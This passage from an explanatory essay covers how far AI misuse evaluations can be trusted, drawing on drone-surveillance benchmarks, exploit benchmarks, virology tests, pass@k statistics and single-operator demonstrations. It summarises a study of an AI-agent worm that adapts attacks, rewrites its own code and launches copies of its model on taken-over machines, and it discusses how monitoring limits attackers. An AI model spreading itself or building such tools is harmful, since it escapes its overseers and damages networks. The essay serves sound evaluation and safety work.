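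Anthropic argues that a model which passes all five subtasks can be expected to do the whole job at least as well as Andon Labs' team did. The team's five programs did work together on the real drone, which gives this argument some support. But programs with equal scores can make different mistakes. A map with a slightly crooked corridor and a map with a missing door may be equally accurate overall, but only the missing door would stop the flight. An end-to-end flight directly tests whether the steps work together.

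The benchmark also gave the models a five-step plan. One participant in the online discussion found the steps "overstructured", since a person looking for someone in a room would just look around and avoid the furniture. Even if a better plan exists, planning is part of the task, and Andon Labs had already done it. A stalker with no knowledge of robotics would have to work out a plan or get a model to do so.

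Benchmarks that divide up the work differently give very different impressions of the same field. *MissionBench* tests whole drone missions from a single instruction, with the model deciding at each step where to go next. It covers 120 missions in five photorealistic environments, and the best of 22 models succeeded in less than 35% of them, though newer models may do better. *DroneBench*, a separate benchmark by Holder, an aerospace engineer, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete several of the tasks needed to build a self-flying drone, including designing its controller. These results are compatible because writing a good controller, matching a reference program on a subtask and completing a patrol are different achievements. "AI can fly drones" is too vague to summarize any of them.

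Anthropic and Andon Labs acknowledge other limits. The drones flew slowly, the tests used one office floor plan and a few people, and nobody tried the system outdoors in a large crowd. Both organizations accept that judging operational capability would take "more realistic and diverse experiments".

The single floor plan seems the most serious of these limits for a benchmark, because a program may succeed by exploiting features of one building. Fable 5, for example, worked out the tilt of the simulated drone's camera to within four degrees by analysing the grout lines between the floor tiles, which it could not have done on carpet. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) guards against this problem in a benchmark for a simulated humanoid robot. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only its notes and code, and then attempts it in ten new scenes with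 different rooms and lighting, so a good score is better evidence that the skill will transfer.

Real opponents would add difficulties not found in an office. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* points out that military drones must work where enemies can jam their links to outside computers. Jamming may cut a drone off from powerful models, and models small enough to run on board have narrower abilities. A stalker in a quiet office building would not face this problem, so the same benchmark result may be better evidence about stalking than about war.

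*Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026) reported that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first model to pass Drone-Bench. The model did better than the human-and-AI reference on all five subtasks, including the map-making that Fable 5 had failed. This removes the known obstacle to an end-to-end flight and makes such a flight likely to succeed, but a pass in simulation only predicts how a real drone would perform in a real corridor.

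### How the press presented the work

NBC News covered the research in August 2026. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person*, a brief with the same headline as NBC's story, opens with a drone that follows its target around a house, "gliding through doorways and navigating around lamps". It adds that the drone flies "(mostly) human-free", directed by programs built with widely available AI models.

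The doorways are the main difficulty, because the best model in Project Pilot could not get the drone between rooms. Only the reference programs, which Andon Labs' staff had written with coding agents, could do that. If the opening scene shows one of those flights, "built with" AI is accurate, but the headline's "AI wrote the code" leaves out the people who helped. The scene may come from a separate flight, since it is set in a house and Project Pilot used an office, but it would raise the same question of who did what.

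A flight by the reference programs supports a level 2 claim (out of six), because it shows that AI specialists can build a person-following drone with AI help. It does not show that a model could do so alone, or that a member of the public could. The brief describes the work as an evaluation but gives no scores, so a reader would not learn that the models were still failing at one of the five subtasks.

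Bloj's headline also goes further than the result by saying that OpenAI's model can operate a drone to watch people in complete autonomy. That describes a flight, but the evidence was a set of scores on five subtasks, each tested separately. The line beneath the headline does mention the five tasks, and the difference is smaller than it would have been a month earlier, because Astra had passed all of them.

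In the same month, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published a different drone story, *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (2026), in which a writer who had set out to make a film about dangerous autonomous machines describes trying to build one. This was one person's attempt and did not use a benchmark. The "(almost)" in the title is useful because readers learn from it at the start that the attempt fell short.

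### What else can change a score

A benchmark score depends on the elicitation as well as the model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, which differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carried forward only the notes the model saved, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure and describes the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the score has almost no room left to rise.

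Neither score is wrong, but the higher one is usually more relevant for judging misuse, because a determined attacker would look for a better harness. Reassuring results can be misleading. Evaluators who tried only the standard harness would have concluded that the model failed at more than a third of the test.

The choice of tasks can matter as much. OpenAI tested Astra on two benchmarks that measure whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks:

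| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |

The first row alone could suggest that the model had mastered the skill, but the second shows that it failed more often than it succeeded. Both rows show Astra well ahead of its predecessor, and that comparison is more trustworthy than either score alone. ExploitBench can no longer measure improvement, so it is now of little use for comparing the strongest models.

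noze lists a third result, 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench labelled June to August 2026. If the label means that the flaws date from those months, there are two plausible reasons for the fall from 100%. The newer flaws may be harder, or Astra may have met some of the older ones in its training data. The second possibility would make the perfect score partly a measure of memory. OpenAI ran the tests on a version without the safeguards of the public product, which is right for measuring capability but means that an ordinary user might get much less.

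### The Virology Capabilities Test

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions. Models have improved greatly since then, and Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* says that chatbots "already match or beat most virologists on technical questions".

The 94% figure is the share of experts that o3 outscored, but readers can easily mistake it for the share of questions o3 got right. If the questions are hard for everyone, a model can outscore nearly all the experts and still give many wrong answers. A novice who relied on the model in a laboratory would get those wrong answers too, and might not recognise them.

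The comparison with experts also covers only written answers. The model's answers were better, but part of a virologist's skill lies in noticing that a culture looks wrong or handling it without contaminating it, and someone can score well on a written test without being able to do either.

Test questions also come with the relevant facts already selected. A novice whose experiment has failed must notice what matters, describe it to the model, judge whether its advice makes sense and carry it out by hand. The benchmark measures only the model's part, so even a perfect score would not show that a novice could do the rest.

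The test is still useful. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests that bad advice and poor manual skill both held novices back, so a model that gives better answers could make a practical difference. A rising score is therefore a good reason to run another trial with people, though we can't use it to predict how much they would gain.

### The case for benchmarks

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that the better evidence usually arrives too late. The trial with novices used models from mid-2025, and stronger ones were available by the time its results appeared in 2026. Researchers can rerun a benchmark as soon as a new model comes out, and they can give 15 or 22 models the same tasks, which would be impractical with human participants. Running a benchmark can be expensive (ARC Prize put the cost of Astra's two results at $26,000 and $19,000), but it requires no laboratory or volunteers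 and puts nobody at risk.

Drone-Bench gave early warning because it scored each subtask separately. The scores showed that a single subtask was holding the models back, and Anthropic and Andon Labs predicted that the whole mission would "suddenly be within reach" once a model could do that subtask. Someone who had seen only the flight into the wall might have decided that autonomous surveillance was years away, but by September a model could do the missing subtask.

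This is a strong argument for using benchmarks to decide when to investigate further, and perhaps when to add a precaution, but it doesn't make a score evidence about attackers. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) says that its evaluations, which include engineering drones to strike a moving target, show how models "have become useful to actors seeking to misuse our platform". High scores can show that a model performs tasks such actors would want done, but a test of the model alone doesn't compare what they can do with and without it.

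The table below compares a demonstration that succeeds once, in the hands of one operator, with a benchmark that tests models without human users.

| Level of claim | Working demonstration | Benchmarked measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The output looks right | Yes, if a competent judge reads it | Yes, for the kinds of question in the test |
| 2. The product works once | Yes, if it passes a functional check | Yes, if the scoring runs the product, though often only in simulation |
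| 3. It works reliably | No, because one success gives no failure rate | Yes, within the benchmark's tasks and conditions, if the results include every run |
| 4. People of a stated skill can get it to work with the AI | Only for that operator | No, because no people take part |
| 5. They do better than similar people without the AI | No | No, because a reference level is not a comparison condition |
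| 6. The gain carries over to real attackers | No | No |

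## What can a single run prove?

A single successful run, like the one in the invented ransomware case, proves that the task is possible under the conditions of that run, even if every later run fails. But it is very weak evidence about how often the model would succeed again.

A single failed run proves even less, because it rules out only a success rate of 100%. The same model might succeed with better elicitation, or the failure may have had a cause outside the model. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which proposes checks on tests of AI agents, runs each task five times and discards any run in which the test environment crashed or the account ran out of credit. Someone who made one attempt and skipped this check could mistake a technical fault for a limit on the model's ability.

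### How much less a failure proves

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview attack two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed all 32 steps of the first, "The Last Ones", in three of ten attempts. It never completed the second, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary computing sections of that network, so AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

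The caution was justified, because the April failures turned out not to be a lasting limit. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Because the version had changed, we can't tell whether better elicitation would have been enough for the April version to succeed.

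*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies this asymmetry by how much a result should change the odds that a model can do something harmful. If a test would report a false success only 1% of the time, a reproduced success multiplies those odds by 100. When even a capable model rarely succeeds, a failure leaves the odds almost unchanged.

Repeated failures to elicit a behaviour can still add up to good evidence that it is not common. Kaur considers a benchmark of 520 prompts on which a model produces nothing harmful. This result cuts the odds that the model's rate of harmful output is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 14. It cuts the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by a factor of only 1.3.

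How much a single run proves also depends on the testers' skill. Suppose a team would draw harmful output from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. A single failure by this team cuts the odds that the model is dangerous ninefold. A failure by someone who would probably have failed with either model barely changes those odds, so a report of a failed demonstration is hard to use unless it describes how the testers tried to elicit harmful output.

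### Putting limits on the success rate

A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives the exact interval for a success rate when all n runs succeed. Its lower limit is 0.025^(1/n) and its upper limit is 100%, so one success in one run gives an interval from 2.5% to 100%. That result is compatible with a model that succeeds one time in thirty or one that never fails.

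The error bars in many AI papers would hide how uncertain the result of a single run is. They rely on the central limit theorem, which needs many independent results, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that small evaluations should use other methods. After one success in one run, the usual formula gives an error bar of zero, as if the success rate were known to be exactly 100%.

Often only one limit matters. Someone who wants to know how reliable a method is at the very least can put the whole 5% allowance for error at the lower end, and someone who wants to know how dangerous it could be can put it at the upper end:

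All n runs succeed: rate ≥ 0.05^(1/n)

No run succeeds: rate ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Number of runs | If all succeed, the rate is at least | If none succeeds, the rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 30 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 97% | 3% |

The 95% upper limit on the success rate after n failures in n runs is roughly 3/n, a shortcut that medical researchers use when a trial has found no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for groups of more than 30 patients but also advises checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, since the formula can't correct for a careless search. The equivalent check for a misuse demonstration is how much effort went into elicitation. The 95% level is a convention, and a government deciding whether a model is safe to release might want 99%. Ten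 failures in ten runs would then leave open a success rate of up to 37%.

Some models have success rates low enough that a small test would probably miss them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known browser flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. If Opus 4.6's true rate was 0.5%, a test of ten runs would have found no successes about 95% of the time.

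Individual runs of the same model can also differ greatly. On one expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents using business software, Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Its best score equalled that of Claude Opus, so comparing only the best runs would not have shown how unreliable Qwen was.

Scores for whole benchmarks vary less between runs than the result of a one-task demonstration, because good luck on one task partly offsets bad luck on another. Even so, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that a benchmark score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they chose. That is enough to make a reported gain of two or three points doubtful.

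### Attempts that nobody reports

The calculations so far assume that we know about every run. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A method that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries. If the write-up reports only a successful try, the method will look as though it worked on the first attempt.

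Selective publication doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Twenty researchers might each attempt a demonstration once, and the one who succeeds has something to publish while the others move on to different work. Every sentence of the resulting paper could be true, and its author might not know that anyone else had tried. News coverage is selective in the same way, because journalists rarely report that an AI system failed to build a weapon.

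Counting one's own failures helps but may not remove the bias. People often stop at the first success, as the researcher in the ransomware case did after three runs. If the true success rate is 5% and many people follow this rule, the rates they report will average about 16%, because a lucky early success produces a very high figure. The researcher's "one in three" is also weak because the third run included a correction by an expert, so the three runs weren't repeats under the same conditions.

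Costs can be reported selectively in the same way. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost less than $50, but they caution that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. It also produced several dozen other findings, so a fair estimate is probably a few hundred dollars per finding. Quoting only the $50 would be accurate for that run but would greatly understate what an attacker would have to spend.

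### One success in several tries, or success every time

Researchers who repeat their runs often report two quantities. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries, given by the formula above. Pass^k is the chance that all k tries succeed, which is p^k. With a success rate of 30%, five tries give an 83% chance of at least one success and a 0.2% chance of all five succeeding.

The share of tasks a model can complete at least once is often much larger than the share it completes reliably. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores were two to three times lower when models had to succeed in all three attempts rather than at least one. Drone-Bench's best and average runs differed for a similar reason.

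In practice nobody knows p, only that c of n runs succeeded. Using c/n in its place gives a biased estimate of pass@k, one that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced what became the standard unbiased estimator, meaning one that is right on average over many repetitions:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success. In AISI's first test on The Last Ones, three of ten runs succeeded. Of the 252 possible groups of five runs, 21 contain only failures, so the estimated chance of at least one success in five tries is 92%. Using 30% for p would have given 83%.

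The matching estimator for success in all k attempts is C(c, k) / C(n, k). *AgentWorld* (2026), a system for testing AI agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials. The estimator puts the agent's chance of eight successes in a row at 2.2%, whereas raising 0.8 to the eighth power gives 17%. The gap is a sign that ten trials are too few to estimate this chance well. A 95% interval for the agent's success rate runs from 44% to 97.5%, so its chance of eight successes in a row could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 82%.

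An attacker may also try far more often than the evaluators did. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n runs per task generally determine the average chance of at least one success only for up to n tries. Beyond that, the answer depends on assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks. If a model fails a task 16 times, the task may be impossible for it, or it may succeed once in 500 tries, in which case it would probably succeed at least once in a thousand. When Singh and Singh simulated 16-run tests from a set of 10,000 runs per problem, the highest possible failure rate at a thousand tries was more than 2,600 times the lowest in one case and only 1.5 times the lowest in another. More runs per task would reduce this ambiguity, but adding tasks wouldn't remove it.

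### Errors across many steps

Drone-Bench's mission had five steps, and the chance of completing a sequence falls quickly as steps are added. If each of ten steps independently succeeds 90% of the time, all ten succeed 35% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the success rate for the whole task. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. Ten runs of each are too few to establish that the newer version was better at this task, since a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 37% of the time if the two were equally good. But a real doubling would not require much improvement at any one step. Over 32 independent, equally difficult steps, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the overall rate from 30% to 60%.

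Being able to retry a failed step matters even more. With a second try at each of the ten steps, the success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, and the rate for the whole sequence rises from 35% to 90%. This works only if the attacker notices the failure and the failure hasn't ruined the earlier work. A program that crashes can usually be restarted, but contamination in a cell culture may destroy weeks of work.

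### When a low success rate is still dangerous

A low success rate is still dangerous when attempts are cheap, private and easy to check. The search for software flaws with Mythos Preview met all three conditions. Runs cost less than $20 each on average, they took place on isolated computers where no target could notice them, and an automatic tool confirmed whether a flaw was real. An attacker then needs only enough money to keep trying, and may be able to afford even a success rate of one in a thousand.

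In laboratory work, one attempt may take weeks and use up materials that the person has to buy. At a 5% success rate, a person would need twenty attempts on average to succeed once. A well-funded state programme might be able to afford this, but a lone actor probably couldn't.

If failures are visible, an attacker may be caught before succeeding. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p and that each failure leads to detection with probability d. The chance of succeeding before detection is then

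p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and an attacker keeps trying until they succeed or are detected, their chance of succeeding is 84% if one failure in a hundred leads to detection, 34% if one in ten does and 10% if half do. Better monitoring can therefore reduce the danger from a model without making it less capable. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The model's three successes in ten attempts are thus evidence about poorly defended networks, and AISI said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

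An attacker who can't tell a good design from a bad one gains little from receiving twenty of them, even if one is good. An imperfect test helps only partly. If 5% of a model's designs work, and the attacker's test passes all of those but also 20% of the rest, only about 21% of the designs that pass will work.

### Fifteen releases of a computer worm

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploited would stop them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm in which an AI agent works out a new attack for each machine it encounters. The team, led from the University of Toronto, reports releasing it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The worm used a freely downloadable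 model small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

| Outcome per run | Average over 15 runs |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities correctly identified | 31.3 (± 1.7) |
| Machines on which it gained administrator-level access | 23.1 (± 3.9) |
| Machines to which it copied itself | 20.4 (± 3.2) |

The worm could rewrite its own code, so the team probed the machines directly as well as checking the worm's logs. On average, the worm copied itself to 62% of the network. Guan and colleagues say that it exploited 73.8% of the network, and Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* repeats that figure, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified.

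The repeated runs rule out a fluke. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the worm must have reached at least nine machines in every run, because a single much lower result would have made the standard deviation larger. Fifteen successes in fifteen runs put the chance of reaching at least nine machines at 82% or more for this worm on this network, whereas one successful run would have supported a lower limit of only 5%. The average is also fairly precise, with a 95% interval of roughly 18.6 to 22.2 machines.

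Repetition also let the team see where attempts failed. The agent identified the right vulnerability in 82% of attempts, and 44% of attempts to exploit one succeeded. Once it controlled a machine, it copied itself 88% of the time. Most exploits failed because of faulty code rather than a poor choice of attack. The worm still spread widely because its copies kept making new attempts. On one machine, whose flaw became public only after the model's training, 13 of 27 attempts (48%) succeeded. If each success came from a different run, the worm took that machine in 13 of 15 runs.

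Earlier evaluations found small models like this one too weak for serious attacks. Guan and colleagues suspect that those evaluations gave the models too little supporting information, which Guan's software supplies at each stage. This is plausible, and if it is right, the earlier failures are a clear case of poor elicitation. Running the same model on the same network with and without the added software would test this directly.

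All 15 runs used the same network, however, and no number of repeats can show how results would differ on another. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate these two sources of uncertainty. Applied to N runs on each of M networks, their formula is

Variance of the average = (variance between networks + variance between runs / N) / M

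Increasing N from 1 to 15 makes the second term much smaller but leaves the first unchanged. With only one network, the team could not estimate the first term. Running one attempt on each of fifteen networks would have given better evidence about networks in general, though the networks would have taken far more work to build. Even then, Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

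The network was unrepresentative by design. Every machine had at least one planted vulnerability and could be reached from every other, and the network had no antivirus software or active firewall. Guan and colleagues accept that their results don't measure the worm's ability to find rare weak points in a well-protected network or to survive active defenders. The worm also took about five days to reach half the machines and made no attempt to hide. Forrester judges that a company would probably have detected it easily. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly treats the study as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt by itself than that it can operate covertly.

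Guan and colleagues also claim more than the 15 runs tested when they write that "self-sustaining AI-driven cyber-threats are no longer theoretical". A self-sustaining worm would run its model on the machines it had taken over, but in these runs the model ran on a shared pool of 30 processors outside the simulated network. In a separate test that started with administrator access to machines with suitable processors, the worm set up its own model and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts (69%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 84%). This is good evidence that the step is possible, but none of the 15 runs included it, so the self-sustaining worm has not yet been tested end to end.

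## What can a single operator show about other people?

Many demonstrations have only one operator, so even repeated runs all depend on the same person's skills. In the invented ransomware case, the third run worked only after the researcher spotted a mistake in the model's code. A hundred more runs would show how often this researcher succeeds with this model, but someone who can't read code might fail every time.

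### What the operator adds

Some of an operator's contributions look like ordinary conversation. An expert knows which question to ask next and which details the model needs. They may also discard a wrong answer without comment, so the transcript shows only a change of subject. Other contributions happen away from the model, such as building software to test its output, paying for equipment, or continuing for weeks after most people would have given up.

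In *Disposable Tooling* (2026), Adam Chester, a senior engineer at the security firm SpecterOps, is unusually open about how much the operator contributed. Chester spent several months getting AI models to write software for simulated attacks, which test an organisation's defences. The aim was to go from one request to a finished, tested product with no human in between. The first attempt relied on little more than the request, and the product did not work. Chester then turned the relevant documentation into a reference guide, added a colleague's guide, supplied code from an earlier project and built test systems that showed the model its errors. Chester also corrected some things by hand along the way, but by the end the model needed no steering during a run.

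Someone who saw only the final runs could truthfully report that nobody helped the model while it worked, because the help had come earlier. How reassuring this is depends on whether other people can copy that help. A reference guide and a test system are files, and a beginner who obtained them might be able to use them without knowing how to write them. The ability to spot suspicious answers is much harder to pass on. An expert's success is therefore stronger evidence that novices could succeed if the expertise is contained in files rather than in the expert's own judgment. Even then, someone would have to test novices with the files to find out whether they could.

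Chester also warns that the post has "no scientific rigor". During the project, Chester switched from one coding tool to another and back, while AI companies kept releasing new features. The final result might have been impossible at the start, and better tools may account for part of the improvement. In any long project by one person, the operator learns while the AI improves, so comparing the first attempt with the last can't separate the two effects. Chester now logs every session automatically, which should make the next project easier to interpret.

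Working well with AI takes more than knowledge of the subject. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed answers that 667 people gave to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two AI models. They estimated each person's ability to work alone and with AI. The two abilities were related, but even on a cautious estimate, ability alone did not predict 38% of the variation in ability with AI. People who were better at inferring what the model knew benefited more from using it, although they were no better at solving problems by themselves.

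Two operators with the same biology degree may therefore get quite different results from the same model. A write-up that gives only the operator's qualifications leaves out part of the explanation for the result. The questions were short and the models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, were weak by current standards, so the size of the effect could differ in a laboratory or a long programming project.

Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people answered questions, either alone or with advice and explanations from an AI that they could not ask anything. On every question that the AI got wrong, people who had seen its advice did worse than people working alone. Those who saw the advice also differed widely in how readily they followed it. An operator who accepts whatever a model suggests will look capable only when the model is accurate, so even the same person's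 success rate may change from one model to the next.

The model's own score also isn't enough to establish how well other people would do with its help. *ChatBench* (2025), which supplied the 667 people's answers, compared what models scored alone with what people scored when using them. The average gap was 21 percentage points when the models answered in the usual test format, which asks only for the letter of the right option, and 10 points when they answered in free text.

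Evaluators can remove some of the variation by first teaching everyone to use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that some studies do this. Most of the practitioners whose views it reports thought that participants should have training or experience with AI tools when the aim is to find the most a model can do. But a result from trained operators is evidence about people who have learned to use AI well, and they may resemble a determined attacker more than a casual one.

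### How much operators vary

The formula that separated networks from runs in the worm study also works for people. If m operators make n runs each, then

Variance of the average = between-operator variance / m + within-operator variance / (m × n)

The between-operator variance measures how much people's true success rates differ, and the within-operator variance measures how much luck affects each person's runs. The square root of the total is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a study's average and the true average for the population.

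Suppose operators succeed 30% of the time on average, and their individual success rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. This would happen, for example, if half of them succeeded 5% of the time and the other half 55%. The between-operator variance is 0.25², or 0.0625, and the within-operator variance is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.0625, or 0.1475.

| Operators | Runs each | Total runs | Standard error |
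|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 46 points |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 28 points |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 25 points |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 12 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 7 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5 points |

Going from ten runs to a hundred hardly helps when one person does them all. In the population of two equal halves, a hundred runs by one operator would give a result close to either 5% or 55%. Either result would be accurate for that operator but about 25 points off the population average. An analyst who treated the runs as a hundred independent results would report a standard error of 5 points or less, far smaller than the actual error.

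The 25 points are an assumption, and a study with one operator provides no way to check it. Even several operators may not be enough if each makes only one attempt. In the Los Alamos pilot study, five volunteers with no laboratory experience had the same AI model, materials and three-day procedure. Three completed the procedure on their first attempt. The other two may have been less able or just unlucky, and one of them succeeded on the second attempt. A demonstration with only one of these volunteers could easily have shown either success or failure.

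Romero-Severson and colleagues think that people differ so much in aptitude, temperament and motivation that formal hypothesis tests make little sense in such studies. They would rather record in detail what happens at each stage. This is good advice for finding out how AI helps, and one operator can contribute a lot to it, since a single set of notes may reveal an unexpected obstacle. But notes on one person can't show how many others would get past the obstacle, which a developer needs to know when a safety policy refers to novices in general. Amazon's framework, which Gupta and colleagues describe, includes a criterion that success must occur across users at a stated frequency, and a study of one operator can't establish whether that criterion is met.

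When many people might attempt a task and a single success would be a disaster, the chance that at least one of them succeeds matters more than the average success rate. If 2% of novices could do the task, a single novice would almost certainly fail, but a group of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one who could do it. One person's failure is therefore least reassuring in such cases.

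### Two novices and their helpers

Matt Smith, a freelance business reporter, described almost building a killer drone in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Smith, who reported having rudimentary computer skills, wanted to show in a documentary that an autonomous weapon was available to anyone who could use a screwdriver, a laptop and Wi-Fi. Four commercial chatbots supplied parts lists and instructions, and the build took months.

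Besides using chatbots, Smith consulted drone experts, hired someone who knew about circuits and remote-controlled vehicles, took advice from specialists in Africa and South Asia, and then paid a local expert to interpret what the African freelancer had said. Wiring diagrams were still missing or wrong, and the drone had several mishaps. The software went much faster. In one day, with a chatbot's help, Smith got the drone's small onboard computer to recognise and track a type of moving object.

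In late July 2026, the drone flew a preset route by GPS, then plummeted to the ground a few feet from where it had taken off. Its program handled latitude and longitude correctly but not altitude. Ordinary consumer drones can follow a preset route, which doesn't involve finding a target. The tracking software had worked on the ground, but Smith describes no flight that used it. The demonstration therefore tested two parts of the planned machine separately, but never the whole machine.

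Smith's failure refutes the initial theory that anyone could do the task, because one counterexample is enough. It is much weaker evidence of how many people could. A hobbyist who had already built a drone might have avoided most of Smith's trouble, while someone who couldn't afford to hire experts might never have got started. Smith's broader conclusion, that AI could not yet teach people to cope with the physical world, is plausible but rests on one person's attempt.

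Joshua Lynch, an American Air Force cadet who had never written code, had a better result with software. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre, describes how he spent three months building an application by telling chatbots what he wanted. He had paid access to three chatbots, took several courses in AI and worked with a mentor from the laboratory's technical staff. He had planned a battlefield application that would include target recognition, but he finished a prototype that analysed maps and drafted planning documents.

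The operator spent most of the three months learning what the chatbots did badly and how to work around it. His final prototype is therefore evidence about a beginner with three months' practice. Someone who gave up after a weekend would have described the same chatbots differently.

Lynch also did not notice that the prototype was sending documents to Google's Gemini model, instead of processing them on his own computer as he thought. This was a serious fault for a military application, and the laboratory says that the prototype was not secure enough for its intended use. A functional check of the output alone would have missed the fault, because the output could still have looked correct, but an experienced programmer might have asked where the documents were going.

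MIT republished the story under the headline *How novice coders can develop AI programs for military applications* (2026). The plural "coders" is a generalization from one cadet. That cadet's success shows that a novice can build a prototype with this much time and support. It is unknown how many other cadets could do the same, and a volunteer who takes on a three-month project is probably more persistent than most.

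The comparison between Smith and Lynch is weak evidence that chatbots can help novices complete software work but not hardware work, because the two differed in their aims, their helpers and presumably their talents. Smith's own experience is better evidence, because Smith could draw on the same general talent and persistence for both tasks but made quick progress on the software and slow progress on the wiring. However, the software might have been easier even without AI, and Smith did not try it that way.

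### What the operator could have done without AI

An impressive product can distract from whether the operator needed the AI. In 2024, for example, Wenus and Lukoszko said that they had made a drone find people and fly towards them after a few hours' work. Live Science mentions an object-detection model (software that picks out people and things in images) but no chatbot. Unlike Smith, the engineers started with technical training and a ready-made drone.

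Suppose an engineer now builds a person-following drone in an afternoon with a chatbot's help, a task much like the one Anthropic describes for Drone-Bench. If two engineers managed something similar in hours in 2024, the chatbot may have saved this one little or no time. If Smith had built the same drone in an afternoon, the chatbot would be a much more likely explanation. A video of the flight would look the same in both cases, so it can't be evidence of uplift without information about what the operator could have done unaided. Wenus said that building such a system took technical knowledge, though he expected AI coding assistants to make it easier.

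Much the same goes for *Robot builds a robot's brain* (Burke, 2025), which reports that an AI model wrote all the code for a drone's command and control system with "minimal human input". The system worked on a real drone in flight. Smith's drone crashed about a year later, which would be odd if the results depended only on how good AI was at the time. But Burke needed software to control a drone, while Smith was also trying to build the drone. The operators were different too, and "minimal" input from someone who knows what a control system needs may help more than months of input from someone who doesn't.

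Asking operators how much the AI helped them is a poor substitute for a comparison condition. The Complex Systems podcast episode *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR* discusses METR's trial of 16 expert software developers, who believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer with it. The slowdown is out of date. A commenter in the forum thread *that one study that proves developers using ai are deluded* points out that METR's follow-up later in 2025, with about 60 people and newer tools, found that AI sped developers up. The developers' misjudgment is still relevant, because they were professionals judging work they did every day. A novice attempting something for the first time has even less basis for judging, with no earlier attempt for comparison.

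### The Nth Country Experiment

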